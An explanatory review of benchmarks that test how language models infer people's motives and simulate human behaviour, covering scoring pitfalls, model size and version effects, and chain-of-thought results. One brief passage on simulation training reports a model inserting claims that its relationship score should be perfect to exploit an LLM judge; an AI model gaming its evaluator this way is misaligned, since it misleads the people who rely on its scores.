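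Earlier work also suggests that software can find relational needs in text. In *What Motivates You?*, Stajner, Yenikent and colleagues (2021) tested automatic detection of the three needs of self-determination theory in short English posts. One of the three, relatedness, is close to Maslow's love and belonging. Their best models, though much weaker than GPT-4o, performed about as well as a trained human annotator. Sorting posts into three needs is easier than choosing among six detailed explanations, and one annotator isn't a very demanding standard. Still, if posts this short reveal a need for relatedness, the problem in MotiveBench is probably not that text fails to express it.

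A simpler possibility is that the wrong options are more plausible in social scenarios. If a hungry student orders a large breakfast, it is hard to think of five convincing reasons other than hunger. Someone who does something for other people could be acting out of affection, gratitude, duty, a wish for approval or a wish to belong, and several of these may be true at once. In the question about Yara and the allergen-safe café, the consensus answer and GPT-4o's answer were both friendly acts towards other people. GPT-4o had apparently recognised what kind of person she was, but its answer was still marked wrong. Close alternatives would lower the scores for esteem as well as belonging, a pattern that neither of Yong and colleagues' explanations is designed to account for.

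The annotators' points would show whether people were also more divided on belonging and esteem. If most of the 105 questions on which no more than three of five annotators agreed come from these two levels, part of the models' apparent weakness is due to uncertainty in the answer key. If people agreed as often about belonging as about food and safety, the explanation has to lie with the models.

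### The weakest labels in MultivationBench

Chung and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each motive, averaged over all the models they tested. The scores for eating, safety and romance are between about 50% and 60%. Self-actualisation, transcendence, status and independence have the lowest scores, between about 20% and 30%.

The researchers attribute this to how much of the story is needed to recognise each motive. A single picture can show someone eating, reacting to danger or kissing a partner. Recognising that someone wants status or is trying to fulfil their potential usually requires knowing about their long-term goals, values or social position. On this account, models can interpret a single scene well but have trouble combining information from many scenes.

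This is plausible, but the experiment with the shortened stories gives it little support, because it doesn't show whether the models ignored the earlier scenes or didn't need them. Repeating the experiment separately for eating and self-actualisation, with people as well as models, would help to decide.

Human scores are given only as averages over all motives, so there is none to compare with a model's score on a single motive. The annotators who wrote the answer key agreed well overall. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8 for Maslow's levels and 0.75 for Reiss's desires. But they may have agreed almost perfectly on eating and much less on independence. If so, an F1 of 25% on independence would partly reflect an unclear category.

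### How rare motives get low scores

F1 for a single motive depends on how common the motive is, even if the model's ability to recognise it stays the same. The score compares the behaviours to which a model gives a label with those that have the label in the answer key:

F1 for one motive = 2 × (behaviours correctly given the label) ÷ (behaviours the model gave the label + behaviours with the label in the key)

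A hypothetical model recognises a motive in 70% of the behaviours where it is present and wrongly attributes it to 10% of the others. The table shows the model's results on 1,000 behaviours when the motive is common and when it is rare.

| | Common motive | Rare motive |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with the motive in the key | 360 | 50 |
| Of these, recognised by the model | 252 | 35 |
| Other behaviours wrongly given the motive | 64 | 95 |
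| F1 | 75% | 39% |

The model recognises both motives equally well, but its F1 for the rare one is about half as high. A rare motive is absent from many more behaviours, so a model has many more chances to add it wrongly, and these mistakes soon outnumber the correct answers.

The frequencies in this example are realistic. In MultivationBench, the most common Maslow level makes up 36% of the correct labels, and the other seven average 9% each. The most common Reiss desire makes up 24%, and the other fifteen average about 5% each. A model could get an F1 of about 53% on the most common Maslow level without reading the stories, by choosing that level for every behaviour. It would score zero on all the other levels.

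Frequency can't fully explain the scores. Eating has one of the best, though it is probably not a very common motive in stories about dinners, road trips and films. But frequency could make the difference between visible and abstract motives look larger than it is, particularly because most of these models select too many motives. An option about personal growth or self-discovery fits almost any action, as in the item about the woman who looks forward to a road trip, so a model that selects everything plausible would choose such options far too often.

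Chung and colleagues could separate the two effects by reporting how often models miss each motive and how often they wrongly add it. If models usually identify self-actualisation when it is present but also often add it when it is absent, they need to be more selective. If they usually miss it, Chung and colleagues' explanation becomes more convincing.

Chance is a smaller concern here than in MotiveBench because even a Reiss desire with 5% of the labels applies to more than 200 behaviours. A gap of 20 points or more between the best and worst groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The order within each group is less certain, and the averages include weak models, such as Nemotron-Nano, that select far too many options.

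### Why self-actualisation does well in one test and badly in the other

Models average 76.5% on self-actualisation in MotiveBench and less than half that in MultivationBench. The two scores aren't comparable, since the first is a share of scenarios and the second is an F1 score. But self-actualisation also ranks differently among the needs in the two tests, perhaps mainly because the term covers different motives in each.

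MotiveBench places two of Reiss's desires, curiosity and idealism, at the self-actualisation level. Chung and colleagues place both at other levels and have only independence under self-actualisation. A good score on the questions about Samantha, the student who keeps thinking about free will, is therefore little evidence that a model can recognise a wish for personal growth.

The tasks also differ. In MotiveBench, a model chooses among six concrete explanations without having to name a need, and Yong and colleagues count the result under the level to which the scenario belongs. A model could know that Harry is lonely and still pick the wrong one of two options about loneliness. In MultivationBench, a model has to decide which of 8 or 16 kinds of motive apply, and it gets full credit for the right kind even if it has misunderstood the details. This could explain why models do well on romance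 there but badly in MotiveBench on love and belonging, the level that contains romance, since recognising that a kiss has to do with romance is much easier than working out why two people are kissing.

Background information matters too. MotiveBench scenarios often summarise a character's life, including job, habits and recent events. The text therefore already contains the long-term goals that Chung and colleagues think models fail to piece together from a story. In MultivationBench, test-takers have to infer these goals from pictures and short descriptions, which may not contain them. The pictures are probably less important, since models get most of their useful information from the text.

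Finally, no model took both tests. The MotiveBench results by level come from 2024 models, which received only text. The MultivationBench results come from mostly newer models, which also received pictures. Changes in the models could explain some of the difference, though it would be odd if newer models had become worse at recognising self-actualisation and better at recognising relationships.

Despite these differences, results from both tests suggest that esteem is at least as likely as belonging to be a need that models read badly, though neither group of researchers emphasises this. In MultivationBench, status and independence are among the motives on which models score lowest. MotiveBench places both under esteem, where models score nearly as low as on belonging. Someone who works late, corrects a colleague or turns down help may want respect or independence, or may just want to get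 the job done, and the behaviour looks the same in each case.

Recognising a need is also different from prioritising it. *PapersPlease* (2025) tests how models prioritise relational needs against existence and growth needs, but a model that ranks relational needs highly there could still misread them in a story.

To find out which needs models recognise worst, researchers could give the same models each scenario twice, once with concrete explanations and once with a list of needs. They would need equal numbers of scenarios for each need, a few hundred if they want to detect differences of around 10 points. They would also need people's scores on every scenario, because some needs may be harder for everyone, and only a comparison with people can show which are harder for models in particular.

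## Model size and model version

Among models tested on motives, those with high scores are mostly larger than the others, newer, or both. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has about seven billion. A newer version, such as Qwen2.5 after Qwen2, usually comes with more training text and better training methods. Size and newness are separate advantages, so comparing Llama 2-7B with Llama 3.1-70B, which differ in both, can't show which of them mattered.

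Yong and colleagues tested enough Qwen and Llama models to separate the effects of model size and model version. The table gives MotiveBench's all-three scores in percentages. Each row covers one version, and each column covers models of roughly the same size.

| Version | 7B or 8B | 13B or 14B | 32B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31.4 | 50.5 | | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58.3 | | | 76.3 |
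| Qwen | 54.1 | 65.6 | | 72.5 |
| Qwen2 | 68.0 | | | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 78.6 |

### Larger models of the same version

Scores rise along every row, but by different amounts. Llama 2 gains 28 points between 7B and 70B, two thirds of them between 7B and 13B. Qwen2.5 gains about 7 points between 7B and 14B, and another 2.5 between 14B and 32B. From 32B to 72B it gains only 0.6 points, roughly one more scenario out of 200, although its size more than doubles.

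Qwen2.5 therefore improves little with size above 14B. Extra size may not help with questions like these, or the test may leave too little room for improvement. The answer key may limit scores on single questions to about 94%, and Qwen2.5-72B already gets 92%. MotiveBench results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The advantage of size also shrinks in newer versions. The largest Llama 2 model scores 28 points higher than the smallest, but in Llama 3.1 the gap is 18 points. For Qwen, the gap falls from 18 points in the first version to 9 in Qwen2 and 11 in Qwen2.5. This is partly because the large models had less room to improve, but the small ones also got much better.

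### Newer models of the same size

On this test, a newer model can outscore an older one more than five times its size. Qwen2.5-14B scores 3 points higher than the first Qwen model at 72B. Llama 3.1-8B scores 27 points higher than Llama 2-7B and almost as high as Llama 2-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

Not every new version improves the score much. At 7B, Qwen gained 14 points with its second version and almost nothing with Qwen2.5. *HumanLLM* reports 71.9% for Qwen3-8B, but that average weights the three sources of scenarios equally, whereas MotiveBench counts Persona-Hub twice. With MotiveBench's weights, the score becomes 70.7%, so the four versions score 54.1%, 68.0%, 68.1% and 70.7%, from oldest to newest.

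The rise from 50.6% for GPT-3.5 to 80.9% for GPT-4o is larger than any of these gains, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so some of the 30 points could come from a difference in size. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sells as a smaller model, scores 75.9%, so much of the improvement probably doesn't depend on size.

A new version changes many things at once, including the content and amount of training text and the instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests), so the scores can't show which change helped. They also don't show that newer models understand people better in every respect, because some of the gain may come from following the answer format more reliably.

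In MultivationBench, which covers newer models, Phi-4-multimodal has an exact match of 39.2%, against 27.7% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Chung and colleagues couldn't run the older model on the longest stories with pictures, but the newer one also leads on short and medium stories. The improvement depended on having pictures, since with text alone the older model's exact match was 17.4% and the newer model's was 5.9%. Llama-4-Maverick has far more total parameters than Llama-4-Scout, a model of the same version, but their F1 scores are 49.2% and 49.1%, and Scout is slightly ahead on exact match.

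### Exceptions and averages

Baichuan2-13B scores 24.6% on MotiveBench, well below the 37.5% of Baichuan2-7B. The larger model probably had trouble with the answer format. The standard prompt requires a single letter with no explanation, and a reply without a usable letter gets no credit, even if the model understands the character. When Yong and colleagues had both models reason in writing first, the 13B model scored 39.8% and the 7B model 29.9%.

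The other exception depends on how one counts parameters. Phi-3.5-MoE has about 42 billion parameters and scores 71.4%, while the older Phi-3-medium has 14 billion and scores 73.1%. But Phi-3.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. It uses fewer than 7 billion, so by that count it is the smaller model. The gap in scores is also only about three scenarios, and Phi-3.5-MoE scores higher on the Persona-Hub scenarios.

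Yong and colleagues report an average of 57.2% for models below 10B, 61.8% for those from 10B to 34B, and 71.3% for larger ones. These averages mix model families and versions. The middle group has only seven members, and without Baichuan2-13B its average would be 68.0%. The average for the largest group matches the reported figure only if it includes all three GPT models, whose sizes are unknown. Without them it would be 72.7%.

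A fairer summary compares models within a version. Across the five rows of the table, the largest model scores an average of 17 points higher than the smallest. That is close to the 14-point difference between the smallest and largest groups, so Yong and colleagues are right about the general trend. But the gain ranges from 9 to 28 points, so the average gives little idea of what to expect from a particular model.

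Yong and colleagues also report that models up to about 13B struggle with complex reasoning and emotions, medium-sized models pick up motivational cues, and models of 70B or more excel at nuanced judgements. The scores don't fit these fixed stages, since Qwen2.5-7B beats Llama 2-70B by almost 9 points. A general description of what 7B models can do goes out of date when the next version is released.

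### How large the gaps are on single questions

The all-three score exaggerates the gaps between models, as it did with the scores by need level. The table compares it with per-question accuracy, which is averaged over the three question types using MotiveBench's weights for the sources.

| Model | All-three score | Per-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 31.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2-13B | 50.5% | 77.9% |
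| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 93.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B trails GPT-4o by 13 points on the all-three score but by only 6 per question. The 6-point gap matters more to someone who wants a cheap model to label motives one at a time. It is not negligible, since Qwen2.5-7B gets 13 questions in a hundred wrong, nearly twice as many as GPT-4o's 7.

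The scoring rule magnifies gaps between good models more than gaps between poor ones. A 14-point gap in accuracy on single questions between Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B becomes 19 points under the rule, while a 6-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o becomes 13. The rule therefore can't have caused Qwen2.5's scores to flatten above 14B, because it widens differences in that range. On single questions, moving from 14B to 72B adds just over one correct answer in a hundred.

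GPT-4o's small lead over Qwen2.5-72B also doesn't come from explaining behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B is slightly ahead on motive questions, with 95.4% against 94.5%. GPT-4o leads by about 2 points on behaviour questions and 1.6 on joint questions, where a model has to predict what someone will do. These differences amount to two to four questions in 200, so the two models are about equally good at this test.

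### Whether the test measures more than general ability

If larger and newer models do better on motives, they may simply be better at everything. Yong and colleagues compared MotiveBench with LiveBench, a benchmark that covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, language and instruction following. Across several popular models, the average correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Yong and colleagues call the motive dimension "robust and distinctive".

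The same correlation of 0.82 could support the opposite conclusion, because it means that a straight-line prediction from one LiveBench dimension accounts for about two thirds of the variation in MotiveBench scores (0.82² ≈ 0.67). A prediction from all six dimensions would account for at least as much as one from the best single dimension.

Whether a correlation of 0.82 is low depends on how strongly LiveBench's own dimensions correlate with each other. If mathematics and language correlate at 0.95, reasoning about motives is a somewhat distinct ability, but if they correlate at 0.8, it is no more distinct than mathematics. The range of models also matters, because almost any two tests correlate strongly when some models are weak enough to fail both and others are very strong. A stricter check would test whether models with nearly equal LiveBench scores still differ reliably on MotiveBench.

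GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 have similar scores in *Social-R1*, which is some evidence that the ability to reason about motives is partly separate from general ability. However, the same pattern would appear if the answer key limited how high the models could score.

### Predicting how answers vary

On MotiveBench, a model has to find the most popular answer. SimBench asks for something harder, the share of people who choose each answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 existing datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, and gave them to 45 models. Their score compares a model's prediction with an even split among the options:

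score = 100 × (1 − distance from the model's prediction to people's answers ÷ distance from an even split to people's answers)

The distance between two sets of percentages is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose that 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. An even split is 20 points away. A model that predicts 80% and 20% is 10 points away and scores 50. A model that predicts everyone will choose A is 30 points away and scores −50, although it picks the more popular answer. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance of an even split across the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people are evenly split.

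The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models scored higher in every family. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models scored −12.0 at 3B, 23.8 at 32B and 27.6 at 72B, so they gained almost 4 points between 32B and 72B, where their MotiveBench scores hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the 72B model understood people no better than the 32B model, and somewhat more likely that MotiveBench was too easy for models of this size, or its answer key too uncertain, to show the difference. The tasks differ enough that this is only indirect evidence.

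Hu and colleagues found that the gains followed the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 7B to 14B parameters should then help about as much as going from 35B to 70B, though the second step adds five times as many parameters.

SimBench scores also correlate with general ability. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects), 0.86 with a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends more on broad, knowledge-intensive reasoning than on narrow skills. This is plausible, but they had comparable results for only eight models. With so few, the true correlation could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro, and from below zero to almost 0.9 for competition mathematics.

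Their clearest result comes from comparing 13 base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more (correlation −0.94), and tuning made predictions worse where answers were most evenly divided. According to Hu and colleagues, tuning rewards a single best response, so a model learns to concentrate on one answer and leaves out others that many people would give.

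One weakness is that base and tuned models were tested differently. Base models were scored on the probability they gave each answer letter, while tuned models were asked to state percentages. Tuned models did better with the second method, so the choice is reasonable, but some of the difference between the two kinds of model may come from the method.

The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all options are equally popular. With two options, a split of about 76 to 24 gives an entropy of 0.8. Most MotiveBench questions are far below this. Even if people split 60 to 40 between two of the six options and ignored the other four, the entropy would be only about 0.38. Most of the benchmark's questions are therefore the kind on which instruction tuning helps, and its scoring doesn't penalise a model for assuming that everyone agrees.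 A high score is good evidence that a model can find the usual explanation of someone's behaviour, but weak evidence that it knows how many people would explain it differently.

### What more computing power is likely to change

Comparisons between published models cannot fully separate size from version, because developers change too much at once. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) used 85 base models with the same design and the same source of training text. The models had 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters, and training each one took 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ calculations. This quantity, called compute, grows with both the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

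They tested three tasks: predicting answers to the World Values Survey from people's country and background, predicting choices in psychology experiments, and predicting an American's survey answers in 2019 from earlier answers. For each they measured the model's loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to what people really answered. They expected it to fall according to a simple rule:

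log(loss) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

Here β is the rate of change, which is negative if more compute helps, and α is a constant. Compute explained 97% of the variation in loss on the experiments, 88% on the long-term survey and 85% on the World Values Survey. Since nothing else about the training differed, these results are much stronger evidence for an effect of scale than the MotiveBench table.

Ziems and colleagues tested 35 published base models of up to 70 billion parameters to estimate how much compute higher accuracy would take. In one gambling experiment, they estimate that raising accuracy from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times more compute. On the long-term survey, the best model reached 65%, and they estimate that gaining 5 more points would take over 1,000 times more compute.

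Such projections are uncertain, and one of them seems too optimistic. For opinions in Myanmar, the researchers estimate that the gap between predicted and actual answers, now 0.48 on their measure, would approach zero with 83 times the compute, assuming that it falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase. But under their own formula, each tenfold increase would shrink the gap by a constant proportion, so it would never reach zero. If 0.25 were the β of that formula, 83 times the compute would leave a gap of about 0.16.

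More compute didn't improve predictions on all the psychology experiments, and the researchers don't expect scale alone to help on about a third of them. These include experiments on risk aversion, and one in which people could use what they had learned about one reward to guess another. To check whether the models only lacked training on these tasks, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5B to 8B parameters on the experiments. The larger models still had no reliable advantage on four of the five hardest tasks, but they did on two easier ones.

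The link with general ability varied just as much. Ziems and colleagues combined each model's results on a range of standard benchmarks into one score and correlated it with performance on each simulation task. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.85. MotiveBench's 0.82 would be near the top of that range, although it comes from different models and benchmarks. The ability to simulate some aspects of human behaviour is apparently much less closely related to general ability than the ability to reason about the motives in MotiveBench is.

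On opinion surveys, general ability explained 60% of the variation between models for Canada and 6% for Pakistan. This link tended to be stronger for countries whose cities appeared more often in the training text. None of these tasks involves questions about motives, but MotiveBench has the features that seem to favour scaling: situations in English, familiar settings and one popular answer. Larger models might gain less on questions about people who seldom appear in English text.

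### Small models trained to simulate people

Developers can also train a small model to make better judgements about people. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* with DITTO, a version of Qwen3-8B. During training, the model attempts a task, and another language model scores the attempt and explains what was wrong with it. The first model then tries again using this criticism. Training on both attempts teaches it to produce improved answers without the criticism.

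On ten tasks, including role play, tracking what characters know and imitating a chatbot's users, DITTO averaged 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4, a far more capable general model, averaged 0.663, and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.533 before the training. DITTO scored higher than GPT-5.4 on six of the ten tasks.

This result is impressive for an 8B model, but Sun and colleagues trained the model on material matched to each task, and GPT-5.4 had no such training. More than half of the 8B model's lead comes from one task, imitating users, where it scored 0.930 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.575. LifeChoices, in which a model predicts the decision of a character in a novel, is the task most like a MotiveBench behaviour question, and GPT-5.4 scored higher on it, with 0.870 against 0.800.

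In *OdysSim*, the same group (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained another 8B model and tested it on 23 tasks. It averaged 64.6, compared with 65.2 for GPT-5.5, 64.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 48.3 for Qwen3-8B. Special training had closed nearly the whole gap on average. The small model did best at conversation and social interaction, but trailed the leading models on most tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. On LifeChoices it scored 82, while the three leading models scored between 84 and 92.

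Other language models assign some of these scores, and a model can learn to exploit these judges. While training a model on social conversations, Zhou and colleagues found that it inserted claims that its relationship score should be perfect. This happened in 20% to 25% of cases, and a penalty nearly eliminated it. MotiveBench uses fixed answers, which prevent this kind of manipulation.

*HumanLLM* uses MotiveBench to test several small models trained on material drawn from real people's posts, blogs and reviews. After the training, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 58.6% to 70.2%, and Qwen3-8B from 71.9% to 74.3%. These averages again give each source equal weight. Llama, the older model, gained much more, perhaps because Qwen3 had already learned most of what the training offered.

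The training material included Amazon reviews and blogs, and half of MotiveBench's scenarios come from the same kinds of source, so familiarity may have helped a little. But familiarity can't explain the whole improvement, because Llama also gained 11 points on the invented Persona-Hub characters. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the raw texts also raised its score by only 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the processed material.

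### How old the scores are

Even with this training, none of the small models matched GPT-4o in *HumanLLM*'s tests, which included no leading model from 2025 or 2026. *Social-R1* reports newer results for o3 and GPT-5, but they aren't all-three scores.

The published MotiveBench scores therefore don't describe today's leading models. They are better evidence about how size and training affect a score than about how well any current model understands motives. Testing a new model would take only 3,600 one-letter answers, six for each of the 600 questions. But the questions are public, so a fair test would need some new ones.

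## Over-rational answers and the effect of step-by-step reasoning

GPT-4o gets about 42 of MotiveBench's 600 questions wrong. Yong and colleagues studied some of these mistakes and concluded that its answers treat people as more rational and idealistic than they are. They also found that almost every model scored lower when told to reason step by step before answering. The two findings rest on different evidence, and there is much less of it for the first. They still seem to fit together, since a model that treats people as too logical might well give less human answers the longer it reasons.

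### Four types of error

Yong and colleagues sort GPT-4o's mistakes into four types:

- Over-rationalisation is choosing what would be logical for the character and overlooking the feelings or social pressures that would move a real person. They see this in GPT-4o's answer about Yara, who the model thought would tell other parents about the café instead of thanking the staff.
- Loose general assumptions are beliefs about what such people usually do, which the model uses in place of the details in the text.
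- Idealism is expecting people to follow moral codes or do something admirable when the text suggests something more practical or personal.
- Neglect of a behaviour's effects is choosing an act that sounds suitable without checking whether it would achieve what the character wants.

A question about the owner of a travel agency seems to illustrate the last type. She wants to make a bigger environmental impact in a competitive market, and believes greener practices could improve the agency's reputation. GPT-4o chose workshops to raise awareness among her employees. The consensus answer is to expand the agency's recycling programme to involve customers. Yong and colleagues object that training employees would not make the agency more competitive.

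### The country singer and the editor

Samantha is a country singer with deep roots in her community. She is working with barbecue cooks across Texas, visiting their restaurants, joining in the cooking and listening to local stories. The question mentions her commitment to authenticity and her audience, and asks what she will most likely do next and why. GPT-4o answered that she would hold a community concert to raise funds, out of commitment to local causes. The consensus answer is that she writes an emotional ballad about her barbecue experiences to deepen her connection with the community.

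Yong and colleagues reasonably call GPT-4o's answer idealistic and loosely reasoned, because nothing in the text suggests that Samantha wants to raise money. The ballad, unlike the concert, uses what she has just been doing. But the consensus answer also depends on a general assumption, that musicians turn their experiences into songs. And its stated motive, connection with the community, almost repeats the wording of the question, so a reader could find it by matching words.

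In one question, Fiona, an editor who lives alone, goes to a pizzeria after a hard week. She values quiet time for reflection and has fond memories of family gatherings at similar restaurants. She listens to familiar tunes and watches families eat together. GPT-4o chose the answer that she writes down her thoughts about the atmosphere out of a need for self-expression. The consensus answer is that she plans to come back with her family because she longs for shared memories.

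The text supports the consensus answer here too, mainly because of the families at the other tables and Fiona's own memories. GPT-4o's answer isn't unreasonable, since Fiona likes to reflect and works with words. But jotting down a few thoughts in a restaurant doesn't seem over-rational or idealistic. Yong and colleagues instead say that GPT-4o relied too heavily on explicit details, such as her job, whereas they criticised its answer about the singer for going beyond the details.

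Several published cases conflict in this way. In one, a different Samantha has survived a car crash and writes about her recovery online. The consensus answer is that she organises small meetings for other survivors, while GPT-4o chose online seminars on mental health. The table compares similar acts in different questions.

| Type of act | Where it is the consensus answer | Where it counts as wrong |
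|---|---|---|
| Doing what one's job suggests | The singer writes a song | The editor writes down her thoughts |
| Thanking or praising the staff | Yara at the café | Fiona at the pizzeria |
| Organising something to help others | The crash survivor's meetings | The singer's charity concert |

The consensus could still be right every time, because the questions differ in their details. But to reach it, a model would have to weigh those details in each case instead of following a general rule such as being less idealistic or paying less attention to people's jobs.

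### How the error types were found

Yong and colleagues took questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and asked it to explain its choice and say why the correct answer was appropriate. They then compared its reasoning with people's choices. The model had originally replied with a single letter, so it wrote the explanation afterwards, and the explanation may have little to do with what produced the letter. Asking anyone to justify a choice also invites logical-sounding reasons. A rational-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that the choice came from excessive rationality.

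Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, told a Claude model about Jake, who puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and explained fluently that the label would override his memory. When asked why, it reversed its answer and explained, also fluently, that Jake knows what he put in the box.

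Yong and colleagues also don't report how many mistakes belong to each of the four types, or whether two people sorting the mistakes independently would agree. Nor do they check whether the same traits appear in GPT-4o's correct answers. If it chose generous acts just as often when it was right, idealism wouldn't explain its mistakes.

The six mistakes that Yong and colleagues print in full are all on joint questions. Judging from its accuracy on each type, GPT-4o gets about 14 joint questions, 17 behaviour questions and 11 motive questions wrong, so the printed cases exclude the two types that account for about two thirds of its mistakes. In two of the six, the consensus answer is more calculating than GPT-4o's. One is the travel agency case, and the other is about James, a stockbroker who notices that younger investors want sustainable investments. In the consensus answer, he markets sustainable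 technology stocks to them. GPT-4o chose a series of online seminars to display his expertise, and Yong and colleagues fault it for not responding directly to market demand, which is closer to saying that the model wasn't rational enough than that it was too rational.

The types are best treated as hypotheses, and they would be fairly easy to test. People who didn't know the correct answers could rate how logical, generous or emotional each option is. If GPT-4o leans towards idealism, its wrong answers should, on average, be rated as more generous than the correct ones.

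### Scores with chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a model to reason step by step before it answers. In MotiveBench's version, the model writes out its reasoning and puts the letter of its chosen answer on the last line.

Writing out their reasoning lowered the all-three scores of 26 of the 29 models. GPT-4o fell from 80.9% to 76.3%. Yong and colleagues report an average drop of 6.9 points for models of up to 34B and 3.1 points for those of 70B or more. The average for the larger models again includes the three GPT models, and without them the drop would be 4.1 points. The average for the smaller models includes a 15-point gain by Baichuan2-13B, which had probably struggled with the one-letter format. Without that model, the drop would be 8.0 points. Smaller models lost about twice as much as larger ones, whether or not these four models are excluded.

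The other two models that improved are GPT-3.5, from 50.6% to 54.5%, and Llama 3.1-8B, from 58.3% to 60.0%. Llama's small overall gain combines a rise of 14 points on the Amazon scenarios with a fall of 11 on the blogs. These swings suggest that something besides the quality of reasoning also changed. For example, some replies may not have ended with a usable letter, but Yong and colleagues don't report how often this happened with either prompt.

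On single questions the drop is smaller. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.1%, or about 12 more wrong answers out of 600. The table shows where the changes occurred, using MotiveBench's weights for the three sources.

| Model | All-three score, direct answer | All-three score, with reasoning | Change on motive questions | Change on behaviour questions | Change on joint questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
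| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 76.3% | −0.7 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.9% | 71.8% | −0.6 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 76.3% | 73.5% | −0.3 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| Llama 2-70B | 59.4% | 53.4% | −4.0 | −2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58.3% | 60.0% | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

Yong and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning can harm judgements about inner motives as well as outward behaviour. However, it hardly affected how well the three strongest of these models explained behaviour, and nearly all their losses came from questions about what someone would do. The differences are small, since 2.9 points on 200 behaviour questions is about six questions, and Llama 2-70B shows a different pattern.

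Two papers from 2024 had already found limits to chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues concluded in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that it helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and others found in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* that it can reduce performance on tasks where thinking also makes people do worse.

### The music producer and the photographer

Yong and colleagues explain the drop in two ways. One is that step-by-step reasoning favours the answer easiest to derive logically, while people pick the one that best fits the situation. The other is overthinking, in which a model considers so many possibilities that it rejects a good answer. They illustrate each with a question that GPT-4o got right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first.

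The paper illustrates overthinking with John, a music producer who has built his career on discovering and mentoring new talent. He offers to produce the first album of Alex, an unknown young musician, and rearranges his schedule to help. The consensus answer is that John believes in Alex's potential and wants to support his growth. GPT-4o went through all six options and narrowed them down to this one and another, that John finds mentoring rewarding. After going back and forth between the two, it chose the second because John had helped young musicians throughout his career, not only Alex.

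That is quite a good argument. Belief in Alex's potential explains why John picked this musician, while enjoyment of mentoring explains why he keeps mentoring people. The question is about what he does for Alex, which slightly favours the consensus answer, but the first fact given about John is that he mentors new talent. Both motives are probably true of him. GPT-4o's long reasoning did change its answer, but the result looks like a different judgement on a close question rather than a misunderstanding of John.

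The other example is about a nature photographer, also called Alex, whose exhibition included images of environmental damage. Several environmental groups have since asked to work with him. The consensus answer is that he makes a documentary series to educate people and inspire action. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o rejected this because nothing suggested that he planned to go into film. It instead chose the answer that he applies for grants to fund environmental organisations, since they had already approached him.

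GPT-4o's objection to the documentary is sound, but it also applies to the model's own choice, because nothing suggests that he raises money for other organisations either. The documentary would at least have him using a camera. Reasoning did lead to a worse answer here, because the model checked one option more strictly than another. Idealism doesn't explain the mistake, since inspiring the public with a documentary is at least as idealistic as applying for grants.

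### Whether quick judgement favours quick answers

Another possible explanation for the drop is the answer key. Yong and colleagues describe the consensus answer as most people's intuitive judgement, reached without much deliberation. If so, a model that answers at once is closer to what the annotators did than one that reasons first. The lower score after reasoning would then show that deliberation changes answers, but not that it makes them worse.

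The annotators weren't rushed, however. They spent about 2.4 minutes on each question, enough to read a short paragraph and six options and think briefly. But they had to do this 200 times, and nobody asked them to write down their reasons. They probably gave most questions some thought but considered only a few at length.

To settle the matter, researchers could ask one group of people to choose immediately and another to write a paragraph of reasons first. If the second group also shifted from John's belief in Alex towards his enjoyment of mentoring, GPT-4o's change of answer would be one that people make too. If they stayed with the original answer, Yong and colleagues' explanation would be much more plausible. It would also help to know how many of GPT-4o's additional mistakes are on the 105 questions on which the original annotators disagreed.

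### Models trained to reason

All 29 models in MotiveBench predate the spread of reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning without being told to, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Results from chain-of-thought prompting may not carry over to these models, because older models told to think step by step have had less training in doing it well.

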